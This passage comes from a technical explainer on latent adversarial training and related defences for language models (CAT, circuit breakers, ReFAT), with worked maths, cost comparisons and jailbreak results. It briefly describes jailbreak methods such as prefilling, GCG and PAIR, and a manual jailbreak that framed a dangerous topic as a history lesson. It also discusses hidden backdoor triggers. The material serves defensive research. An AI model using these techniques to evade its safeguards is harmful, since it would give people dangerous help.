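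5. Hold δ fixed, run the model with it, and update the weights so that the model does better despite the perturbation.
6. Train on ordinary examples without any perturbation, to preserve the model's usefulness.

Steps 3 and 4 are projected gradient descent (PGD). The projection is the shrinking. With a bound of 6, for example, a perturbation of length 7.5 is multiplied by 0.8. The adversary needs several steps because g is not a simple sum like the one above, so the most damaging direction changes as δ changes. PGD finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss in step 5 can be lower than the true maximum. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values found in the current batch, so that they don't drift into an irrelevant part of the space.

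Without step 6, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried two ways to prevent this. One is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless requests with helpful answers. The other penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a frozen copy of the original:

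$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to the next token w. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is 0. If the original gives two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51. The KL penalty generally worked better. A possible reason is that fine-tuning makes the model imitate the answers in the dataset, which may be worse than the ones it would have given itself.

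### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Casper and colleagues use an untargeted objective, in which the adversary pushes the model away from the desired output but not towards any particular alternative. Developers therefore need only examples of good behaviour. But the adversary can score well by making the model produce nonsense, which teaches the model little about resisting competent bad behaviour.

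Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted attack, in which the adversary pushes towards a chosen bad output ỹᵢ:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

To train refusals, they use a harmful request x with two completions, a harmless one, c, and a harmful one, r. Writing P(r) and P(c) for the probabilities the perturbed model gives to the two completions, the losses for one example are

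$$L_{\text{attack}} = \underbrace{-\log P(r)}_{\text{towards harmful}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log(1-P(c))}_{\text{away from harmless}}$$

$$L_{\text{defence}} = \underbrace{-\log P(c)}_{\text{towards harmless}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log(1-P(r))}_{\text{away from harmful}}$$

The adversary changes δ to lower the attack loss. The developers then change the weights to lower the defence loss plus the loss on ordinary examples.

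In a simplified example where each completion is a single choice, P(c) is 0.90 and P(r) is 0.05 before the attack, so the attack loss is 5.30 and the defence loss is 0.16. If the adversary finds a perturbation that changes P(c) to 0.10 and P(r) to 0.80, the attack loss falls to 0.33 and the defence loss rises to 3.91. The weight update now has a large error to correct, although the model was already refusing the request in ordinary use.

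Researchers disagree about the best "away" term. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tried −log(1 − P(r)) and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They minimise log P(r) instead. This quantity has no lower limit, so training could keep pushing an already tiny probability towards zero, to the detriment of everything else. To prevent this, they reduce a term's gradient to a thousandth of its strength once the term passes a chosen value. Sheshadri and colleagues got good results with −log(1 − P(r)), so the best choice probably depends on the rest of the setup.

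To use a targeted attack, developers need to know what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it. For the model that produces catastrophic output when given the factors of RSA-2048, they would need an example of that output but not the factors. The example doesn't have to be exact. In their backdoor experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues took the harmful completions from a separate dataset rather than from the backdoored model's own output.

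### Which tokens and layers to perturb

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the activations for the prompt, not those for the completion. The adversary computes δ using the harmful completion, and the model then trains on the harmless one. The two completions have different words and often different lengths, so a perturbation computed for the fifth word of one has no clear meaning for the fifth word of the other. Perturbing the completion would also make the adversary's task too easy, because it could push each position directly towards the next harmful word.

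Changes to the prompt can still affect the whole reply. In a transformer, the calculation for each token draws on the activations of earlier tokens, a mechanism called attention. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, analysed how perturbations spread this way in models that classify text. Suppose a defence corrects the activations only at the last token, T, while earlier tokens keep perturbations Δₜ. They prove that the change in what the last token receives from attention is at least

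$$\Big\| \sum_{t<T} a_t W \Delta_t \Big\| - E_{\text{attention}} - E_T.$$

aₜ is the weight that the last token gives to token t, and W is the matrix that converts activations into the information passed along. The two E terms allow for changes in the attention weights and for errors in the correction at T. If the sum is larger than these terms, the attack gets through even though the defence has repaired the last token. If it is smaller, the result guarantees nothing. In the experiments, a defence covering a stretch of final tokens did much better than one covering only the last.

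The adversary can also act at several layers at once. For example, it can add one perturbation at layer 8, let the altered activations pass through to layer 16, and add another there. Each perturbation has its own bound, and the adversary optimises them all together. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results this way than with a single layer, and settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers. For jailbreaks, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of a 32-layer model.

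This rule of thumb comes from experiments, not theory. One plausible explanation is that a harmful concept may be easy to reach at one layer but not at another, so an adversary that attacks four layers is less likely to miss it. Casper and colleagues had attacked a single layer, usually an early one in language models, such as layer 4 of 32. In an image classifier, they attacked the activations after the last main processing block.

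### A configuration from 2026

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used LAT as a comparison for their own jailbreak defence and published these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | Prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless completion |
| Places attacked | Embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24 |
| Perturbation bound | L2 norm below 6.0 |
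| Search for the perturbation | 16 PGD steps, learning rate 0.001 |
| Weights trained | Low-rank adapters of rank 64 |
| Weight updates | 4 per iteration, learning rate 0.00008 |
| Length of training | 500 steps |

The model's first layer, the embedding layer, turns tokens into lists of numbers. A low-rank adapter freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-64 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 524,000. Training roughly 3% as many weights saves a lot of memory.

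In this version, the adversary perturbs the model's activations to increase the loss on the harmless completion minus the loss on the harmful one. The developers train the model to reduce that difference.

### What the training costs

Researchers usually compare training compute by counting passes through the model. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass computes the gradients of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning uses one of each per update. LAT with k search steps uses about k + 1 of each, with k to improve the perturbation and one to update the weights. Attacking more layers adds no passes, because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

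Sheshadri and colleagues compared the total number of passes each method takes with the number for plain refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests without any adversary. LAT took 9 times as many and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 is an adversarial training method that searches for strings of tokens that make the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. It can use gradients to pick promising replacements for a token, but each replacement is a jump to a different token, so it has to run the model on many candidates to see which helps. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, one R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for a perturbation of the word embeddings.

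These counts exaggerate the difference in running time, because graphics processors (GPUs) can test many candidates in parallel. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, LAT used about 730 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. That is still a large reduction, and it let LAT run on a single GPU in under 12 hours.

The search for perturbations still takes more computation than any other part of LAT, and He and colleagues estimate that an 8-step search accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic. They reduce this by searching on a smaller copy of the model and applying the resulting perturbation to the full one. To make the copy, they score each neuron in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. They then remove the lowest-scoring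 quarter. This moderately reduces robustness but cuts the computation per training step by about 20%, or by 29.6% on average when they also train a small correction to the activations instead of all the weights.

A simpler way to reduce computation is to take fewer search steps. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a single step of the maximum length the bound allows. The resulting model was about as robust as one trained with ten steps, but it lost slightly more usefulness. Developers can also reuse a perturbation for several weight updates. If all four updates in the 2026 configuration use the same perturbation, each iteration needs 16 + 4 = 20 forward and 20 backward passes, or 5 of each per update, excluding those for the ordinary examples.

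### Practical difficulties

LAT has a short objective but is hard to set up. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They also had no principled way to choose ε, because a distance in activation space has no obvious meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of bounds in every experiment and found that the dataset and layers mattered too. They needed to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle numerical errors to keep training stable. Their attempt to combine LAT with R2D2 was unstable, and they left it for later work.

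The ordinary examples don't always protect the model's abilities. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found that a LAT-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.13 on harmless requests, compared with 0.78 for the original. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24% to 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their LAT version of the same model complied with 96% of harmless requests. The tests differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that developers should check usefulness under several test conditions.

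Narrow training data can also make a model respond to the wrong features of a request. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that many harmful requests in the standard datasets are blunt commands such as "Tell me how to build a bomb". A model trained with R2D2 refused that request but also refused "Tell me a story", and it answered both when they began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to react to the grammar as well as the danger. The researchers saw the same pattern when they chatted with their own models, although those models refused far fewer harmless requests in a test that used blunt commands. A stronger adversary doesn't solve this problem if the training prompts are all phrased alike.

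### Random perturbations and perturbed words

The simplest variant replaces the adversary's perturbations with random ones. Casper and colleagues trained some models with random perturbations of the same size as LAT's to check whether the adversary's search makes a difference. It should, because random noise is a far weaker test than a directed change of the same size. If g is a weighted sum of d activations, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/√d of the effect of the worst one of equal length. With 4,096 activations, that is 1/64, or less than 2%.

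Another variant keeps the search but moves it to the embedding layer. This is continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues. It is equivalent to cutting the network so early that f only turns tokens into embeddings. Each token gets its own perturbation and bound, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. The adversary follows only the sign of the gradient, moving every number up or down by the same amount:

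$$\delta^{\text{new}} = \delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log P(r)\big),$$

where α is the step size. A second version, CAPO, drops the ordinary examples and instead measures how the model's preference for the harmless completion has changed from that of the frozen original. The original has to run without the perturbation, because perturbing both made training unstable in a closely related setup.

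CAT is closer to real text than LAT, but *MixAT* (2025) points out that its perturbed embeddings still generally don't correspond to actual words. MixAT therefore combines real rewordings of the prompt with small changes to the embeddings. The rewording can take the prompt far from the original, and a gradient search then explores small variations around the reworded prompt with little compute.

Some theoretical work also examines how far the protection from this training might extend. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theoretical and experimental evidence that training against text suffixes of one length also protects against quadratically longer ones. If that holds widely, developers could train against short attacks, which take less compute, and still protect models from long ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial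 Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies the version that perturbs embeddings, using theory about how models learn from examples in a prompt. These results concern attacks on prompts, so they don't show that LAT would find a hidden switch deep in a network.

### Circuit breakers and ReFAT

Two other methods work on the activations without a gradient search for perturbations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the internal states that a model passes through while producing harmful text. They train a copy of the model so that its activations on such text become unlike the original's. For harmful text xₛ and ordinary text xᵣ, the loss is

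$$c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r \big\| h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \big\|_2.$$

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The "max" stops training from pushing them past a right angle. The second term keeps the model's activations on ordinary text where they were before training. Training starts with all the weight on the first term, which breaks the harmful states, and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

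A well-behaved model would normally refuse a harmful request instead of entering those harmful states, so Zou and colleagues remove the request from some of the training text and keep only the harmful answer. When an attack later gets the model to start a similar answer, its activations should move away from the harmful states and its text should become incoherent. The advantage over LAT is that developers need to cover only the harmful outputs, not the ways of causing them. But the method relies on different attacks producing similar internal states, and training includes no adversary to search for attacks that don't.

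ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, does perturb the activations but calculates the change directly. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, average a model's activations over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference gives a "refusal direction", which the model uses to recognise danger. Writing r̂ for this direction scaled to length 1, they remove it from the activations h:

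$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h).$$

If an activation h is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 4). The model then has to learn to refuse without its most obvious sign that a request is harmful. ReFAT removes the direction on only some training passes, and it recalculates the direction every four steps because the model keeps changing.

Yu and colleagues argue that this approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could find. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones and found that it was among the most damaging when taken from the last few layers. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random directions have so little effect in a space this large. Real jailbreaks provide better evidence. Four different kinds of attack all moved the activations away from the refusal direction, and restoring its normal value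 largely stopped them from working. However, some attacks still succeeded against ReFAT-trained models, often by getting them to use another language or an unusual style of English that wasn't covered by the examples used to compute the refusal direction.

Because ReFAT needs no search, it costs little more than refusal training. Yu and colleagues counted the passes needed for each training step:

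| Method | What the adversary changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | Removes the refusal direction | 1.5 | 1 |
| CAT | Word embeddings | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | Activations in the residual stream | 11 | 11 |
| R2D2 | Text added to the prompt | 2,566 | 6 |

Developers can also keep LAT's algorithm and change what it trains on. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), Le and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and trained the model to agree with the good traits and disagree with the bad ones. In the targeted form they describe, the perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for LAT on about 150,000 ordinary and 4,500 harmful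 examples. The training data contains no harmful requests, so any protection against them depends on the model applying the traits in situations that the training didn't cover.

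## Which perturbations are a fair test

The LAT objective doesn't specify how the adversary may change the activations. An adversary with too much freedom can force failures even in a safe model, but one that is too restricted will miss real failures. Christiano's condition, that the adversary can produce every natural failure but can't force one every time, describes the right amount of freedom but doesn't give a way to measure it.

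### A worked example

Suppose the later part of a network reads two activations, h₁ and h₂, and computes a score for harmful output, z = −2h₁ + 3h₂. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

An input that produces the activations (1, 0) has a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12. The most damaging perturbation points in the direction of the weight vector, (−2, 3), whose length is √13, or about 3.61. A perturbation of length ε in this direction raises the score by about 3.61ε.

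Now suppose that ordinary inputs never change h₁ and move h₂ by at most 0.2, while a rare trigger moves h₂ by 2.

| Case | Change to (h₁, h₂) | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | (0, 0) | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| Worst ordinary input | (0, 0.2) | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| Adversary with ε = 0.5 | (−0.28, 0.42) | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Adversary with ε = 1 | (−0.55, 0.83) | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| Rare trigger | (0, 2) | 4.00 | 0.98 |
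| Adversary with ε = 2 | (−1.11, 1.66) | 5.21 | 0.99 |

No single value of ε gives the right answer for both the model with the trigger and the model without it. If the trigger doesn't exist, a test with ε = 0.5 overstates the risk, because the adversary changes h₁, which no input does, and moves h₂ twice as far as any ordinary input does. If the trigger does exist, the same test gives less than half the true risk. A bound of 2 covers the trigger, but the adversary then reaches 0.99 whether or not the trigger exists.

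### States that no input can produce

Most combinations of activations cannot be produced by any prompt. Pythia-70M, a small language model that Fort (2023) studied in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, represents each token at each layer with 512 numbers of 16 bits each. Those 8,192 bits allow 2⁸¹⁹² patterns. But the model's vocabulary has only 50,304 tokens, so just after the embedding layer each token can have only 50,304 of those patterns. More are possible deeper in the network, where a token's activations also depend on the tokens before it. Still, a prompt of n tokens contains at most about 15.6n bits of information, while its activations at any layer have room for 8,192n.

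Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces. For each prompt, they define a function of the model's weights that is zero exactly when the steered state matches the state from that prompt. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and it isn't zero everywhere, so the weights that make it zero have probability zero. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them reproduces the steered state is also zero. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

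The theorem covers only exact matches, so it is less informative than it sounds. Changing an activation by a billionth would almost surely make the state unreachable by this standard, even though the model would behave almost exactly as before. A perturbation is a fair test only if some real input produces a state close enough to cause the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of whether such inputs exist to later work.

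Their experiments suggest that the distance can be large. On three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion weights, a search algorithm recovered the original prompt from natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got back the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered behaviour. They also tried prompts containing up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. So a prompt and a perturbation can cause the same behaviour through quite different internal states.

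Letting the adversary use unreachable states makes the search easier but causes some false alarms. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* suggests that LAT might make up for failures developers don't identify because of this relaxation. But the perturbation bound also rules out some reachable states. In the worked example, the bounds of 0.5 and 1 both rule out the trigger.

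Tests on activations and tests on inputs can therefore disagree. Mishra and colleagues attacked a LAT-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 with 572 harmful requests. Forcing the reply to begin with "Here", an input-space attack, had made the original model comply 93% of the time but never worked on the LAT version. Steering the LAT version's activations worked 91% of the time. Neither result establishes whether some prompt would make the LAT version comply.

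### How little control can force an output

Fort measured how much output an adversary can dictate by controlling a few activations. Each attack started with a random prompt and a random string of target tokens. A gradient search of 300 steps then looked for a change to the activations of the first a tokens, just after the embedding layer, that would make the model produce the target. The attack counted as a success only if every token was right. The longest target that the attack could force half the time was roughly

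$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa f a}{n},$$

where f is the fraction of each token's activations that the adversary may change, n is the number of prompts on which the same perturbation must work, each with its own target, and κ is a constant for each model.

κ was about 24 for Pythia-70M and between 119 and 128 for a version with 1.4 billion weights, so controlling one token's activations in the larger model was enough to dictate more than 100 tokens of output. On the smallest Pythia model, putting 100 tokens of unrelated text between the perturbation and the output did not visibly weaken the effect. With 2,000 tokens in between, controlling one token's activations still dictated about 8 tokens of output.

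The targets were random strings that the models would almost never have produced on their own. An adversary with this much control could force a harmful sentence from a perfectly safe model, so its success wouldn't be evidence of a fault. However, the finding is about how few positions the adversary has to control. The attack has no stated limit on the size of the perturbation, so it doesn't show that an adversary with a small ε could do the same.

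When Fort replaced tokens in the prompt instead of changing activations, he needed to replace about 8 tokens to control one token of output. The activation attack was far stronger per token, but the two attacks were within about a factor of two of each other per bit the adversary controlled. The activation attack is therefore stronger mostly because the adversary controls many more bits per token. Developers could use random targets to calibrate their own adversaries. If an adversary can force the model to output random strings under a given set of limits, those limits are too loose for developers to learn much from a forced harmful answer.

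### Do perturbed states resemble natural ones?

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they edit activations to learn how a model works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that, with many editing methods, edited states often fall outside the model's natural distribution. This divergence is harmless in directions that later layers ignore, but "pernicious" if it activates hidden circuits, so that the model gives the expected output through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network there is no ground truth about which edits succeed for the right reason.

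A hidden circuit, one that stays inactive on ordinary inputs, is a nuisance to someone studying a model's usual mechanism but may be exactly what someone looking for rare catastrophes needs to find. Data from ordinary inputs can't distinguish a circuit that only a rare trigger activates from one that no input could activate, because both are inactive on those inputs.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the length of steering vectors with the changes in activations that real inputs cause. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and then the same examples with the answers shuffled. They measured the natural change as the distance between the two sets of activations at one layer, on the last token of the prompt. The vectors that steered the models towards the right answer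 were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model.

The reference was the effect of copying the correct activations into the last token at that layer and every later one. The full-size vectors had 54% and 82% of this effect, but less than 2% when the researchers shrank them to the natural size. Copying the correct activations in at one layer alone also did almost nothing, although the resulting state was natural by construction. An adversary limited to natural changes at a single layer and token could therefore miss behaviour that depends on several layers or tokens at once, even though the results for the shrunken vectors seem to suggest that a fair adversary should make only small changes.

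The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. LAT's adversary searches for the most damaging direction instead of using an average, so it may need much smaller changes than these vectors do.

### Limiting where and how much the adversary can change

If developers keep the adversary out of the last few layers, they have to inspect those layers by other means, which is feasible only if the number of excluded layers stays small as models grow. Sheshadri and colleagues got good results without this limit, using an adversary that also acted at layer 30 of 32 but could change only the activations for the prompt. The activations at the last prompt token directly determine the first token of the reply, but a change at layer 30 can affect later tokens only through attention in the few remaining layers or through the choice of that first token. Restricting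 which positions the adversary can change can therefore partly substitute for restricting the layers.

A sparsity limit restricts the number of activations the adversary may change. The original Surgeon proposal suggests about 10% of a layer, to prevent the adversary from replacing the whole state. Fort's formula implies that control falls in proportion to the number of activations changed, but with κ at 128, a tenth of one token's activations would still dictate about 13 output tokens. In the worked example, an adversary that may change only one number would change h₂ and, with ε = 0.5, reach 0.38 instead of 0.45. The limit can also exclude natural changes. If a model spreads a concept over many activations, a real input that evokes the concept changes all of them slightly.

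In the worked example, a norm bound caps the rise in the score at 3.61ε, so a small ε can't force an extreme output. But the bound allows the same distance in every direction, including directions in which real inputs never move the activations. Developers can start with a small ε and increase it as the model becomes more robust. They could also express ε as a multiple of the natural change in activations between related prompts, which would at least make its size interpretable.

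Clipping keeps the activations within a range that real inputs produce. Casper and colleagues describe taking the minimum and maximum across all neurons in the batch. If that means a single range for all neurons, the limit is loose. In the worked example, that range would be −0.2 to 1, and the adversary with ε = 1 ends at (0.45, 0.83), so clipping would not change it. A separate range for each activation would fix h₁ at 1 and limit h₂ to 0.2, which would give the correct figure of 0.20 for ordinary inputs but hide the trigger. Separate ranges would still allow impossible combinations, such as different values for two activations that are always equal on real inputs.

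### Staying close to natural states

A normalised distance measures each activation's change relative to how much that activation usually varies. Whitening also accounts for how activations vary together. If h₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ordinary inputs and h₁ hardly varies, a bound of two standard deviations gives a worst case of about 0.20. The trigger is 20 standard deviations away, so this test would miss it too.

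The evidence for these distances is mixed. Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between normalised and ordinary distances. Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening when training Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They measured how familiar the model was with the books after giving it summaries of them, and tested its general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Distance used for the bound | Familiarity without LAT | Familiarity with LAT | MMLU without LAT | MMLU with LAT |
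|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.116 | 0.039 | 45.6% | 43.9% |
| Whitened | 0.130 | 0.119 | 43.2% | 44.0% |

With whitening, LAT removed much less of the unwanted knowledge but didn't reduce general ability. The whitened runs also used low-rank adapters, so the two rows differ in more than how distance is measured.

Natural activations may also lie along a curved surface, or manifold, which whitening can't describe. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along such a surface with steering in a straight line. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between non-neighbouring concepts, and sometimes gave unrelated tokens more probability than any of the concepts. Steering along the surface produced outputs more like natural ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for steering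 along a manifold to shift a model's predictions towards a chosen distribution.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) takes a more general approach, training a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, on a language model's activations. Researchers can use it to keep steered activations close to natural ones. It could also restrict a LAT adversary by penalising states to which it assigns low probability. However, its estimate of what is natural would depend on the inputs used to produce its training data. If none of those inputs contained the trigger, the penalty may well rule out the state the trigger produces, along with states that no input could produce.

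Another option is to let the adversary change only directions with a known meaning. ReFAT does this with only the refusal direction. Shih and colleagues provide unusually strong evidence that such an edit can produce a state that the model treats as real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They located the 16-dimensional subspace of layer 12 activations that encoded this bit, and flipped the bit without changing the written text.

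The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit hadn't just pushed the model towards a fixed output. An adversary limited to such edits would raise few false alarms. But this test relied on a task with known rules, and developers looking for an unknown trigger don't know which direction encodes it.

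### One perturbation for every prompt

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether models trained to forget hazardous biology still had the knowledge. They required each attack to use the same change for every prompt. An adversary that attacks each multiple-choice question separately could push the model towards the correct letter even if the model didn't know the answer. A universal perturbation has to help with questions that have different answers, so its success is better evidence that the model has the knowledge. Their latent attack applied a norm-bounded perturbation at layer 5 to the tokens of a fixed introduction that came before every question.

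Sharing a perturbation across prompts helps because, under Fort's formula, the number of tokens an adversary can dictate per prompt is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. But sharing alone isn't enough. With κ at 119, a 12-token introduction and 64 questions, the formula gives 119 × 12 / 64, or about 22 tokens per question, and an answer needs only one. This is a rough extrapolation, because Fort tested at most 8 prompts at once and the attack had no stated norm bound. Testing the perturbation on questions the adversary didn't use to construct it gives stronger protection.

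Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks may also be easier to interpret and better at targeting the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour. A universal perturbation suits a model in which the same internal change can trigger the harmful behaviour on any prompt. It is likely to miss a failure that needs a different change for each prompt, such as a plan that depends on the details of the task.

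## Results against jailbreaks, unfamiliar attacks and recovered knowledge

Training on perturbations that no input could produce can still help if it makes the model more resistant to real attacks. Several groups have tested this on image attacks, jailbreaks, and attempts to recover knowledge that developers had tried to remove. LAT usually makes models harder to attack through their inputs, but it does little against someone who can retrain the model. It also makes models less useful, by an amount that ranges from slight to severe.

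### Attacks left out of training

LAT's largest published gain over ordinary adversarial training is on images. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared LAT with adversarial training on the pixels and with random perturbations of the activations. They then tested the models with 18 kinds of attack not used in any of the training. The original set of attacks had 20, but they left out two that made small pixel changes of the type used in the adversarial training.

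Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so a single score is misleading. The researchers therefore ran each method with several perturbation bounds, saved the model at several points in each run, and plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack. The models that no other model beat on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and all of them came from LAT. The improvement in the area under each method's own frontier was 68% larger for LAT than for pixel-based training.

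In most pixel-based training runs, most of the saved models were less robust to the 18 attacks than the model had been before training. Some runs helped, and earlier work with the same attacks also found benefits, so the harm is not inevitable. A developer who tested only with the attacks used in training would not have noticed the harm.

The gain on text was much smaller. Casper and colleagues trained a language model, DeBERTa, to recognise passages in which a person gets injured, and tested it on passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. LAT's improvement was only 1.1% greater than that of adversarial training, and its advantage was mostly among models that balanced ordinary and robust performance evenly. One likely reason is that the two methods were more alike than in the image experiment, where adversarial training changed pixels and LAT changed activations near the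 end of the network. On text, adversarial training perturbed the word embeddings and LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24.

In a third experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then tried to make it forget the undesirable text by training it on 10,000 desirable examples. On one dataset, LAT gave a better trade-off than perturbing embeddings. On the other, the model's losses on the two kinds of text rose and fell together whichever method they used, probably because the texts were so similar.

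Casper and colleagues tried attacking several layers and chose one that gave good performance on both ordinary and attacked inputs. Developers preparing for an unknown attack can't measure robustness to it, so they should expect a smaller gain to the extent that the choice of layer relied on the held-out attacks.

### Jailbreaks

The image and text experiments included no jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 are below. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean that fewer attacks succeeded. Scores for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

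| Attack | How it works | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks openly | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | A second model keeps rewording the request in response to the replies | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | Makes the reply begin as if the model had agreed | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | Uses gradients to find tokens to add to the request | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
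| GCG | Uses a later version of the same kind of search | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | Adds many examples of compliance as well as the tokens | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

The LAT model is much less vulnerable than the original to prefilling and GCG, but plain refusal training accounts for about 84% of the fall in each attack's success rate. Adding LAT halves the remaining success rate for prefilling and cuts it by about three-quarters for GCG. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but adding LAT made it less vulnerable than the original.

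The last column also includes adversarial training on the embeddings, so the Llama 3 results don't isolate the effect of attacking deeper layers. The Llama 2 experiments separated the two, and the version with LAT was the most robust on average. It also matched or beat R2D2, which needs much more compute, on all but one measure. LAT with an untargeted adversary was about as good as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

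These scores come from an automated grader, StrongREJECT, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether an attack succeeded. After checking examples by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks graded as successful had actually failed. The true rates may therefore be lower, and a difference as small as that between 0.009 and 0.000 means little.

However, a low score doesn't mean that attacks are hard to find. Automated attacks on Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model produced an average score of at most 0.068. The team also tried to break the model by hand, which they found relatively difficult, but one style of prompt worked. It presented a dangerous subject as part of a school history lesson, then moved from the history to a practical question. This ordinary-sounding conversation requires no gradients, second model or technical skill.

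### The cost in ordinary ability

LAT made Llama 3 only slightly less useful, by the measures Sheshadri and colleagues used. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.638 to 0.613, and its conversation score fell from 0.839 to 0.829. It still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Plain refusal training left all three measures almost unchanged.

A later comparison suggests that these measures missed some of the damage. Le and colleagues used LAT as a baseline for Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), which replaces harmful requests with statements about personality. They also included CAT, which perturbs word embeddings. In the table below, TAP is an attack in which a model explores many rewordings of a request as branches of a tree.

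| Llama 3 version | GCG success | PAIR success | TAP success | Harmless requests | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
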